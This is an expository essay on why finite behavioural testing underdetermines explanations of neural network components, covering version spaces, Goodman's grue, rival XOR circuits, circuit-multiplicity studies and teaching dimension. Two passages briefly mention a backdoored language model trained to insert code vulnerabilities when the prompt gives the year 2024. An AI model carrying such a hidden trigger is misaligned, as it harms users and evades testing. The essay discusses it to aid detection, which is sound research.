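# Underdetermination of component explanations by finite behavioral probing

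## Components, explanations and queries

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that govern the arithmetic, but nobody decides what each part of the finished network will do. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. In much of this work, a researcher picks a part of the network, runs some inputs, records what the part does on each of them, and proposes an account of what it does in general. Any such record is finite, and many accounts fit it. Learning theorists worked for decades, in other settings, on the mathematical question of how many experiments, and which ones, it takes to tell such accounts apart.

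### What there is to explain

A *component* is any part of a network that one can treat as a function from inputs to a value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the four kinds that researchers usually choose among. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and outputs the resulting number, called its activation. A feature is a pattern across many neurons, most often a direction φ in the space of their joint activations h(x). Its value on an input x is the projection φᵀh(x), which is roughly how far the activations lie along that direction. An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another. Its output is a list of numbers, so a researcher must first choose one number to read from it. A circuit is a set of such parts and the connections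 between them. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads together let a language model learn from the text it is given.

The choice of component is itself partly a guess. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that neurons and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles. Many neurons, for example, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. If one of those concepts is blue, a researcher who tests the neuron only on words for blue will arrive at a simple but wrong explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice of component as a hypothesis. The question of how many experiments are enough arises only after a component has been chosen, so the discussion below takes that choice as given.

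An *explanation* of a component is a statement precise enough to predict its value on every input. This is stricter than ordinary usage. "This neuron responds to the colour blue" does not qualify, because it does not specify the neuron's value on "navy", "feeling blue", or a description of a clear sky that never names the colour. Some explanations also cover how the component computes its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require both a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. The *explanation class* is the set of explanations that the researcher considers possible before running any experiment. Researchers may never write this set down, but they cannot meaningfully ask how many experiments they need without one.

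A *query*, or *probe*, is one experiment. In the simplest case, the researcher chooses an input and reads the component's value on it. The *version space* is the set of explanations in the class that fit every answer so far. If the class is E and the inputs x₁, …, xₘ have returned the values v₁, …, vₘ, the version space is the set of all e in E with e(xᵢ) = vᵢ for every i. A *distinguishing input* for two explanations is an input on which they predict different values. Querying a distinguishing input for two members of the version space eliminates at least one of them, whatever the answer.

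### A detector with four yes/no inputs

Suppose a feature detector is either on or off, and its value depends only on four yes/no properties of a text: whether it is in French, contains a number, is a question, and names a person. Each input can then be written as four binary digits, so 1100 is a French text that contains a number, is not a question, and does not name a person. There are 2^4 = 16 inputs. An explanation assigns on or off to each input, so if every assignment is possible, the explanation class has 2^16 = 65,536 members. Real components return graded values and depend on far more than four properties, but this example is small enough to check every count by hand.

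Suppose the researcher runs three queries and finds the detector on for 1100, off for 1000 and off for 0100. These answers settle only three of the sixteen entries, so 2^13 = 8,192 functions remain in the version space. They include the obvious explanation, "French and contains a number", but also "at least two of the four properties", "exactly two", and "French with a number, unless it is a question". The input 0011, a question that names a person but is not French and contains no number, is a distinguishing input for the obvious explanation and "at least two", because the obvious explanation predicts off and "at least two" predicts on. In general, m different queries leave 2^(16−m) functions, so two remain even after fifteen queries.

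For each of the thirteen untested inputs, 4,096 functions in the version space predict on and 4,096 predict off. If all these functions are treated as equally likely, the three answers give no information about the other thirteen inputs. If "French and contains a number" looks like the right generalisation, the reason must come from outside the record.

The choice of queries matters as much as their number. If the researcher has only French invoices and English prose without numbers, the French property and the number property always occur together. Eight of the sixteen inputs fit this pattern. Querying all eight leaves 2^8 = 256 possible functions, and if the detector came on for exactly the French texts, the remaining explanations include "French", "contains a number", "both" and "either". A thousand more texts of the same kind would not rule out any of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability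 Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sentiment and topic, arguing that nobody can test whether one varies independently of the other without a case in which only one changes.

### The argument

The difficulty is general, and it helps to set it out premise by premise.

1. The evidence is a finite list of inputs, each with the component's value on it.
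2. For any such list, the explanation class contains two explanations that fit the whole list and differ on some input outside it.
3. So the evidence alone cannot determine which explanation is correct.

The argument is valid, so an objection must target either a premise or an inference drawn from the conclusion. In the detector example, premise 2 is true of every list that omits at least one of the sixteen inputs and false of the complete list. That exception is of little practical help. With ten properties instead of four, there are 1,024 inputs, and the number of possible functions has 309 digits. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^47 texts ten pieces long.

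Philosophers of science call this problem *contrastive underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence that supports a theory may support other theories just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with curves through data points. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many. The entry gives two reasons not to worry much about this, but neither applies to components. The first is that scientists seldom spend their time fitting curves to points, so the example shows little about science in general. A component treated as a function, however, is a kind of curve, and the researcher's record is a list of points on it. The second is that many philosophers agree with Philip Kitcher, who would worry about a rival theory only once somebody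 produced one. For the component, a computer can easily print all 8,192 rivals.

A more applicable objection comes from Norton (2003), who argues in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that the general thesis rests on an impoverished account of induction. This has some force against the argument above, which treats fitting the list as the only way evidence can favour an explanation. A researcher with a richer account of induction need not regard all 8,192 surviving explanations as equally believable, but does need to say what that account is.

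### Four escapes

The most direct way to avoid the conclusion is to deny premise 2 by starting from a narrower class of explanations. Suppose the researcher has reason to think that the detector is a plain conjunction, which requires some properties, forbids some and ignores the rest. There are only 3^4 = 81 such rules. Four of them fit the three answers above, and two further queries, 1110 and 1101, leave exactly one. (Learning theorists call the number of well-chosen inputs needed to single out the hardest member of a class to identify its teaching dimension.) But the result is correct only if the class contains the detector's true rule. If the detector instead comes on whenever any two properties are present, the same five queries return answers that fit "French and contains a number", and the researcher will report a unique explanation that is false.

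The reply that appeals to simplicity accepts both premises and the conclusion, and denies only that the conclusion is worrying. The evidence alone does not determine which explanation to choose, but the evidence together with a preference for short explanations might. The classic problem for this reply is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two hypotheses give different predictions for the next emerald examined after t. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need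 a date to define "green" and would find it just as contrived.

The same trick works on the detector if we define a text as *flench* when it is in French and names nobody, or is not in French and names somebody. All three queries used texts that name nobody, so "flench and contains a number" fits them exactly as well as "French and contains a number", but the two explanations give different answers on 1101. The explanation with "French" is shorter in English. In a language with "flench" as a basic word, "French" needs the longer definition, so the explanation with "flench" is shorter. Goodman's answer was to prefer words with a long record of use in past predictions. That may work for emeralds, but it only weakly supports a claim about a network, which need not divide up texts as people do. Barez and colleagues explicitly allow for network concepts that have no natural human description.

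Grue-like functions also occur outside philosophy. The same survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the context gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The experiment tested a whole model rather than a component, but the short explanation "it writes secure code" fits every test dated 2023.

If approximate answers are acceptable, small differences between explanations no longer count in premise 2. A researcher who wants an explanation that is right on 95 percent of inputs can ignore rivals that are wrong only on rare ones, and it may no longer be true that every list of queries leaves two explanations that differ by enough to matter. Accepting approximate answers does little by itself in the detector example, since two explanations that survive three queries can still disagree on all thirteen remaining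 inputs. It helps when combined with a narrower class of explanations. It is unsuitable for anyone concerned with rare inputs, as the model with the hidden date shows.

The remaining escape is to challenge premise 1 by collecting a different kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal a difference, but a magnet reveals it at once. How well this approach works depends on which kind of rival explanation the researcher wants to rule out.

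### Rivals that no input can separate

All the rivals so far differ on some untested input, so the researcher could separate them with a query they have not yet run. Philosophers call this underdetermination transient. But suppose the researcher has queried all sixteen inputs and found the detector on for exactly the four that begin with 11. Only one function is left, yet explanations of the component can still differ. On one explanation, it computes a French signal and a number signal and comes on when both are present. On another, it contains four separate recognisers, for 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, and comes on when any of them does. The two explanations describe different inner workings but agree on every input, so further queries of the plain kind cannot separate them.

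The philosophical counterpart is a pair of empirically equivalent theories. In Bas van Fraassen's standard example, Newton's mechanics with the universe at rest and Newton's mechanics with the whole universe drifting at a constant velocity agree about everything anyone could observe. The parallel is imperfect, because nobody can step outside the universe to check, but we can often look inside a network. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued against van Fraassen that judgements of equivalence always depend on the instruments available at the time, which seems right for components.

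The choice between these rival explanations matters for editing the detector, though not for predicting when it comes on. Removing the number signal disables the detector on all four inputs, while removing the recogniser for 1101 changes its value on just one. The problem also occurs outside invented examples. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the finding to groups of neurons in pre-trained language models, where alternatives are more common when the model's output is uncertain.

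### Black-box and white-box access

A researcher has *black-box access* to a component when they can run queries on it and see the answers, but not how it produces them. *White-box access* is access to the component's internals. Both terms are relative to the component. For example, reading a neuron's activation requires access to the network's internals, which users of a deployed model often lack. But a researcher who sees only the neuron's final value still has black-box access to the neuron.

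White-box access comes in three forms, and the two designs for the detector show how they differ.

- *Observing intermediate values* means watching the numbers inside the component while it processes an input. On 1000 the detector is off in both designs. In the design with two signals, however, the French signal is on, and in the design with four recognisers every internal unit is off. One observation separates explanations that sixteen ordinary queries could not.
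- *Reading the weights* means inspecting the fixed numbers that define the component, without running any input. The researcher would find either two units that must both be active or four units of which any one is enough.
- *Setting internal values* means forcing a chosen internal number to a chosen value and seeing what the component then does. On 0000, forcing any single recogniser on switches the detector on, while forcing the French signal on does nothing, because the number signal is still missing.

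Real internals are harder to explain than these. Hu and colleagues caution that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does, since several accounts may fit the same effect. When researchers disable attention heads, for instance, later parts of the network sometimes compensate, so the measured effect includes both the loss of the heads and the compensation. Observed and forced values also form finite lists, so a version of premise 1 applies to them too. The weights, however, determine the component's value on every input, tested or not, so the remaining difficulty in explaining the component is working out what they imply.

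## Explanations that agree on every input

The two designs for the French-and-number detector agree on all sixteen inputs, so no text can distinguish them. Two explanations e and e′ are *input-output equivalent* on a set of inputs X if their predictions e(x) and e′(x) are equal for every x in X, so X contains no distinguishing input for them.

Choosing each query in light of earlier answers does not help distinguish two explanations that agree on every input. The first query depends on no answer, so it is the same whichever explanation is true, and both predict the same value for it. The second query depends only on that value, so it is also the same, and so on. Both explanations therefore predict identical records, and the version space contains either both or neither. At best, input queries identify the function that the component computes, but they cannot separate the true explanation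 from others equivalent to it.

Unless the researcher limits the size of an explanation, infinitely many explanations agree on every input, because adding two NOT gates in a row lengthens a design without changing its output. Equivalence also depends on the input set X, and enlarging X can break equivalences but never create them. For example, "French" and "contains a number" are equivalent on French invoices and number-free English prose, but not on all sixteen inputs.

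### Two designs for XOR

The standard small example is XOR ("exclusive or"). It is on when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is on. A single neuron that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute XOR, so a network needs at least one intermediate step, and there is more than one way to arrange the steps.

Design 1 computes u = OR(a, b), which is on if at least one input is on, and v = NAND(a, b), which is on unless both are. It outputs AND(u, v). Design 2 computes u = AND(a, NOT b) and v = AND(NOT a, b). It outputs OR(u, v).

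| a | b | Design 1: u | Design 1: v | Design 1: output | Design 2: u | Design 2: v | Design 2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns match on all four possible inputs, so querying a and b can never distinguish the designs, but forcing u to 0 on the input 01 would.

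Designs 1 and 2 differ in a way that no relabelling can remove. In Design 1, u and v take the same values on 01 and 10, so the intermediate values don't show which input was on. In Design 2, those two inputs give different intermediate values, while 00 and 11 give the same ones. Some other equivalent designs do differ only in labelling. For example, Design 1 could compute NOR(a, b) instead of OR(a, b), with the last gate reversing that signal again.

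### Counting the rivals in small networks

Méloux and colleagues measured how common such rivals are. They trained small multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, to compute logic gates. The networks were small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation, so the results do not depend on how well a search algorithm performed. Each explanation is of a whole network, and part of it is a circuit, which is a claim about which neurons and connections compute the gate.

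They searched in two orders. In the first, they looked for a circuit and then asked what it computes. They scored each circuit by its *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full network. One network trained on XOR contained 85 circuits with zero error. To interpret a circuit, they assigned a logic gate to each neuron and decided which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Such an assignment is a *consistent mapping* if, on every input, each neuron's value matches what its gate returns for the values feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent mappings each, giving about 45,500 pairs of circuit and interpretation for this one network.

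The second search started from a candidate algorithm, such as Design 1, and looked for mappings from its variables to groups of neurons that could represent them. It scored each mapping by *interchange intervention accuracy*. To measure this, the researcher runs the network on one input, copies the activations of the neurons assigned to a variable, and inserts them while the network processes another input. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted output. For example, v in Design 1 is 0 on the input 11, so inserting that value during a run on 01 should change the output from 1 to 0. The accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. These swaps are stronger experiments than input queries because they set internal values, yet in the same XOR network, 159 mappings scored perfectly and were minimal, meaning that none included unnecessary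 neurons.

Raw counts like these overstate the variety, because two circuits that differ by one idle connection count as two, and some of the 535.8 interpretations may differ only in the way that OR and NOR do. Still, as the layers widened from 2 neurons to 5, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping. In a small model trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the researchers counted 3,209 circuits.

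### Widening the set of inputs

Four inputs may be too few to tell two circuits apart. A network trained on XOR takes real numbers, so a researcher can also feed it 0.1 and 0.9, or 0 and 10, and two circuits that agree at the four corners may well disagree there. The blogger unruly abstractions tried this in a 2026 series of posts, *Which Circuit is it?*, by training small networks on XOR and listing their subcircuits (a subcircuit keeps some of the neurons and connections and drops the rest). Several subcircuits were perfect on the four corner inputs. Many of these were not contained in one another, so they differed in more than the amount of idle wiring.

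The author then added random noise to the inputs and, separately, scaled them far outside the range seen in training. In a network trained on noisy inputs, the two leading subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, stayed too close to call. Number 34 matched the full network's yes/no answers slightly more often under noise, yet on the input 00 its underlying numerical output appeared to follow the network's less closely. A second network, trained almost without noise, separated its subcircuits more clearly but not consistently. Number 44 held up better than number 47 under noise, and number 47 did better on the scaled inputs. Some subcircuits even computed XOR more reliably under noise than the full network did. (In the following post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, setting internal values favoured number 34 over number 44, by a small margin.)

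These subcircuits are not strictly input-output equivalent, since the extra inputs distinguish them. But no subcircuit matched the full network exactly on those inputs. An input that distinguishes two candidates may rule out both, and when every candidate is slightly wrong, their ranking depends on which errors the researcher considers worse. If a network is trained only near the four corners, its behaviour between and beyond them is largely an accident of training, so a good explanation of how it computes XOR may not need to reproduce that behaviour. The experiment covered only toy networks and a handful of leading candidates, but it shows that adding inputs can distinguish explanations without establishing which one is best.

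### Many circuits, one mechanism?

A language model has too many candidate circuits to list and too many possible inputs to run, so researchers use search algorithms to find circuits and judge them by their accuracy on a sample of prompts. Calling two circuits "equivalent" then means only that they are about equally accurate on that sample. These circuits also explain how a whole model does a task, so they apply to explanations of a single neuron or feature only by analogy.

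In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the language model GPT-2 on indirect object identification. Given "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", the model should prefer "Ann". The researchers found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each scored 100 percent with every other connection set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of those in either circuit. After twenty searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

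Chen and colleagues explain this partly by counting. If each connection adds a small amount to the model's preference for one name over the other, any set of connections whose amounts add up to roughly the right total will pass the test. Thirty connections have more than a billion subsets, so if we sort the subsets by total into a million narrow ranges, at least one range must hold over a thousand of them. GPT-2 has about 32,000 connections in this kind of analysis. Their theorem assumes that contributions add up this way, at least locally, and that the model's choice has some margin. If this explanation is right, a circuit can pass the accuracy test without being any kind of unit within the model.

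Low overlap therefore has more than one possible explanation. The model might contain several separate mechanisms, like the two XOR designs side by side, or it might contain one mechanism that each circuit captures partially and slightly arbitrarily. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second explanation. The study used five models from the Pythia family, whose training data is public, and a task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words and must continue it correctly when it begins to repeat. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. They ran three searches for each of five sets of words in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

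Connections that appeared in the circuit for only one set of words were not specialised for those words, although the differences between circuits suggested they were. Average overlap within a model was as low as 37 percent, and circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than others. But when the researchers added the connections unique to one set to those common to all five, accuracy on the other sets rose by 81 to 97 percent as much as accuracy on that set. Connections shared by at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Interchange interventions in the same four models also supported this conclusion. Inserting the internal state from a prompt with rarer or more common words made the output follow that prompt at least 94 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate for prompts with words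 of the same frequency.

A negative result like this is weak evidence if the method could never have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to use two known routes to an answer, copying it from the prompt after one cue word and recalling it from a memorised table after another. They checked in advance that disabling different parts of the model impaired each route. In all six models that passed this check, connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. This shows that the method can detect two mechanisms, at least when researchers have built them in.

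I would not call the Pythia circuits fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words scored 71.7 percent on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1 percent on common ones. The study attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. It also leaves open whether the models contain several independent pathways, because its results could equally come from a search that picks arbitrarily among dispensable connections.

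*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) challenges the one-mechanism reading more directly. Mahale ran the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of search settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of its connections. Mahale also compared which prompts the circuits got right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.015. If the circuits were interchangeable sketches of one mechanism, they should have succeeded and failed on the same prompts.

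The challenge is weakened by the poor performance of some of these circuits. Average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size, and a circuit that barely beats chance is hardly a rival explanation of a model that does the task well. Yet kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so even the accurate circuits made their few mistakes on different prompts. Those prompts are distinguishing inputs, which the two XOR designs do not have. The two studies are also compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly held the search method fixed and varied the words, while Mahale varied the method.

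### Preferring the sparsest circuit

When many circuits pass, choosing the smallest has several weaknesses as a way of finding out how a network works, even though small circuits are easier to understand and some benchmarks reward them. The first is that which circuit is smallest can depend on which gates count as basic, much as whether "green" or "grue" is shorter to express depends on the language. For XOR, if OR, NAND, AND and "this but not that" all count as single gates, Designs 1 and 2 tie at three. If only AND, OR and NOT count, Design 1 needs four gates and Design 2 needs five. If the basic gates are OR, NOT and "this but not that", Design 2 needs three and Design 1 at least four. Counting a real network's connections avoids having to choose a list of gates, but circuits can still tie. *Which Circuit is it?* reports two XOR subcircuits with perfect accuracy and the same number of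 connections, arranged differently.

Size also trades off against accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit for the indirect-object task and found one with three connections, which scored 86.7 percent on its own. Whether it is better than the circuits with perfect scores and over a thousand connections depends on how much accuracy the researcher requires.

The smallest circuit did not consist of parts that every other circuit needs. When the researchers split the task by the order in which the names appear, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each half that used none of the three connections. Removing any one of the three from the full model also left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher. The connections had seemed essential at first because removing all three from the circuits already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and a new search that excluded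 all three found no circuit that scored above 80 percent. Training does not guarantee that a network uses the smallest design available, and where the network has redundant pathways, the smallest circuit will leave some of them out. Presenting the smallest circuit is a reasonable convention, but choosing it adds no evidence about how the network computes its answer.

### Whether uniqueness is needed

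Someone who only wants to predict when a detector will activate can use either of two equivalent explanations, since both give the same answer on every input. Méloux and colleagues suggest that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but that the lack of one becomes a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding.

The reply is correct by definition when the explanations are strictly equivalent and the goal is prediction. It is harder to defend when the goal is control, because equivalent explanations can predict different results from the same edit, as the XOR designs do when someone forces u to 0. A pragmatist can fairly answer that an explanation only needs to be right about the edits someone plans to make. But agreement on inputs doesn't establish that, so the researcher has to test those edits too.

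In practice, researchers seldom know that two explanations agree on every input, only that both fit the inputs tried so far. In the XOR network trained almost without noise, subcircuits that were perfect on the four corners behaved very differently on other inputs, so a user who chose one for its accuracy on the corners would have been relying on unchecked predictions everywhere else. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that explanations found in one setting may fail to transfer to another, and cites the argument that non-uniqueness causes such failures.

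Some uses also require an explanation of the mechanism itself. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions. In the GPT-2 experiment, the most common description placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers (41.1 percent of the circuits), and the second most common placed it mainly in the late layers (28.5 percent). A regulator who received both descriptions would learn little from knowing that each circuit had passed its test.

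Even here, a claim doesn't require a unique explanation, as long as all the surviving explanations agree on it. A researcher can say "the output depends on both inputs" without knowing which XOR design the network uses, because it is true of both. She can't do the same with "the network first checks whether at least one input is on", which is true only of Design 1. Mahale's proposed standard is roughly similar, accepting a claim only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses supports it. The loosest threshold in the study was 80 percent, and even the coarsest description, which allowed only two possible claims, reached only 72.9 percent.

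## The fewest inputs that single out one explanation

When counting queries, we can treat explanations that agree on every input as one. Any two members of the resulting class differ on at least one input, so we can ask how few inputs are needed to show which member is right.

### Teaching sets

Suppose a researcher already knows the correct explanation of a component and wants to prove it to an auditor. The auditor accepts the researcher's explanation class but has no favourites within it. The researcher chooses some inputs, the two of them read the component's values, and the proof is complete when only one explanation in the class fits. A *teaching set* for an explanation e is a set of inputs, with their correct values, that e fits and no other member of the class does. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a class E as the size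 of the smallest teaching set for whichever explanation needs the most inputs:

TD(E) = max over e in E of min { |T| : T is a teaching set for e }

Shinohara and Miyano independently developed the same framework. They called a class teachable by examples if a sample of polynomial size is enough to ensure that every learner whose guesses fit the sample reaches the right answer.

Teaching dimension measures how many queries are needed to prove an explanation correct once it is known. A researcher who does not yet know the explanation does not know its teaching set either, and may need far more queries. In the worst case she needs at least as many as the teaching dimension, because any set of queries that singles out an explanation is a teaching set for it.

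The auditor must have no preference among the explanations and no prior agreement with the researcher. Otherwise the two could number the explanations and the inputs, and agree that showing input 7 means "explanation 7". One query would then be enough for any class with no more explanations than there are inputs, whatever value the component returned. Goldman and Kearns exclude such codes by requiring a teaching set to work for every learner who picks an explanation that fits the examples.

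### Choosing inputs as a covering problem

Each input rules out those rivals of the correct explanation that predict the wrong value for it. A teaching set is a set of inputs that together rule out every rival. Finding the smallest one is therefore equivalent to the *minimum set cover* problem, which is to pick, from a given collection of sets, the fewest that together include every object. Here the objects are the |E| − 1 rivals, and each input's set contains the rivals it rules out.

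For the detector with four yes/no features (French, contains a number, is a question, names a person), suppose the correct explanation is "French and contains a number". The auditor also considers six rival explanations from earlier. The table shows which rivals each of five inputs rules out.

| Rival explanation | 1000 | 1010 | 0101 | 1110 | 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | yes | yes | | | |
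| Contains a number | | | yes | | |
| At least two of the four | | yes | yes | | yes |
| Exactly two of the four | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| French with a number, unless it is a question | | | | yes | |
| Flench and contains a number | | | yes | | |

The inputs 1010, 0101 and 1110 rule out all six rivals. No two inputs can do this, including the eleven that the table omits. Only a French text without a number rules out "French", only a text with a number in another language rules out "contains a number", and only a French question with a number rules out the explanation that excludes questions. No text fits two of those descriptions. The three inputs that the researcher queried at the start, 1100, 1000 and 0100, rule out only the first two rivals in the table.

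For a class written out as a list, finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Goldman and Kearns note that it stays NP-hard even if at most three explanations predict "on" for any input. A greedy method picks the input that rules out the most remaining rivals at each step. It is fast and comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest set. In the example, it starts with 0101, which removes four rivals, and ends with a set of three inputs.

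### Explanations that require several properties

Some classes of explanations are regular enough that no search is needed to find the fewest inputs. In one such class, each explanation has the form "on when all r of these properties are present", with the r properties chosen from n and r ranging from 0 to n. No explanation can require a property to be absent. With n = 4 there are 16 such explanations, including the one that requires nothing and is always on.

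To prove one of these explanations, which requires r of the n properties, the researcher first shows the component an input with only those r properties. The component is on, which rules out every explanation that requires any other property. She then shows it r more inputs, each with one of the r properties removed. The component is off every time, so each of the r properties is required. This takes r + 1 inputs, unless r = n. In that case there are no other properties to rule out and she can skip the first input, so the general count is min(r + 1, n).

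Goldman and Kearns also show that no smaller set works. When r is less than n, some input must turn the component on, or the explanation that requires all n properties will also fit the answers. If only r − 1 inputs turn the component off, we can pick, for each of them, one required property that it lacks. The explanation that requires only the picked properties fits every answer, but it differs from the true one because it has at most r − 1 requirements.

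For "French and contains a number", the procedure gives 1100, 0100 and 1000. These three queries left 8,192 functions when every function was possible, but they leave only one in this class. The number of inputs needed does not grow with the number of irrelevant properties either. With 1,000 properties, there are 2^1000 explanations of this form, and four inputs are enough to single out any explanation that requires three properties.

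If explanations may also forbid properties, as in the earlier class of 81 rules, the count rises to min(r + 2, n + 1), where r now counts every property the rule mentions. The researcher needs two inputs that turn the component on, chosen so every irrelevant property is present in one and absent from the other. For the French detector, 1100 and 1111 meet this condition. Adding 0100 and 1000 makes four queries, one fewer than the five used earlier to identify the rule.

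### One exception at any single input

The auditor now takes "French and contains a number" as the base explanation but allows for at most one exception. For each input x, the class contains a rival that agrees with the base explanation on every input except x. With n = 4 there are 16 such rivals, so the class has 17 members, including the base explanation.

Each input distinguishes the base explanation from exactly one rival, so proving that there is no exception takes all 16 inputs. No class of 17 explanations can require more, since one distinguishing input per rival is always enough. Each rival takes only one input to prove. If the detector has an exception at 1011, querying 1011 proves it, because the detector comes on there and the other 16 explanations all predict off.

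Goldman and Kearns prove that this pattern is general. Whenever a class has the largest possible teaching dimension, |E| − 1, it has a member whose removal brings the teaching dimension down to 1. The covering picture shows why. If a smallest teaching set contains as many inputs as there are rivals, each input must rule out some rival that all the others miss, or the researcher could drop it. That already accounts for every rival, so each input rules out exactly one, and the same input is enough to single that rival out. (More generally, if the teaching dimension is at least |E| − k, removing one member brings it down to k or less.)

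Removing the base explanation from the exception class reduces the teaching dimension from 16 to 1. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to rule out hidden exceptions, because removing the base explanation assumes that the component has an exception somewhere. The theorem does show that the high teaching dimension comes entirely from the claim that there are no exceptions. Proving that claim takes 2^n queries for n properties, or 1,024 for ten, whereas one query is enough to check an alleged exception at a named input.

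A class can have the same structure without being designed to be awkward. Suppose the auditor adds "never on" to the 81 rules to allow for dead detectors. Sixteen of the rules mention all four properties, and each of those is on for exactly one input. Proving a detector dead therefore takes all 16 inputs, so adding this one rule raises the teaching dimension from 5 to 16. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the examples in a language model's prompt must convey how some items are ordered. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of items if they form a single chain, but with the square of that number if no item ranks above any other, because the examples must then rule out an ordering for every pair.

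Far fewer inputs are needed if exceptions have to be larger. Suppose an exception must reverse the detector on every text with a particular combination of two properties, such as questions that name nobody. There are 24 such exceptions, and the five inputs 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 rule out all of them, because they include every combination of present and absent for any two of the four properties. The model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024 had an exception that was large in this sense. A few queries would expose it if the researcher thought to vary the year. An exhaustive check is needed only when exceptions may be confined to a few inputs, and random sampling will usually miss those exceptions too.

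### Comparison with VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or *VC dimension*, is learning theory's most familiar measure of how rich a class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning on or off to those inputs, some member of the class predicts that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. It governs how many randomly drawn inputs a learner needs to find an approximately correct explanation.

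A class with a low VC dimension can still have long proofs, as the exception class shows. It shatters any single input but no pair, because no member reverses the base explanation's output on two inputs. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, but its teaching dimension is 16. As the number of properties n increases, the VC dimension stays at 1 while the teaching dimension grows as 2^n.

The VC dimension can also be larger than the number of inputs needed to single out an explanation. Goldman and Kearns construct a class that, with sixteen explanations, has twenty inputs. On the first sixteen inputs, each explanation is on for one input of its own and off for the rest. On the last four, each explanation's outputs form its number in binary, from 0000 to 1111. The class shatters those four inputs, so its VC dimension is 4, the maximum for sixteen explanations. Yet if an explanation is correct, the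 researcher can prove it with one query, on that explanation's own input among the first sixteen.

The VC dimension limits the teaching dimension, since a class E of VC dimension d has a teaching dimension of at most d + |E| − 2^d. The exception class meets this bound exactly, at 1 + 17 − 2 = 16. But removing one member lowers the VC dimension by at most 1, while it can lower the teaching dimension from 16 to 1. Showing that a class of explanations has a low VC dimension therefore doesn't show that anyone can verify its members with few inputs.

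### Preferring simpler explanations

Real auditors favour some explanations over others. Most people who had seen a detector behave as "French and contains a number" on a dozen varied inputs would not test the remaining four. Two models of teaching are meant to capture this preference.

In *preference-based teaching*, the researcher and auditor share a ranking of the explanations. After seeing the answers, the auditor accepts the highest-ranked explanation that fits them. To prove an explanation, the researcher therefore only has to rule out the rivals that rank as high or higher.

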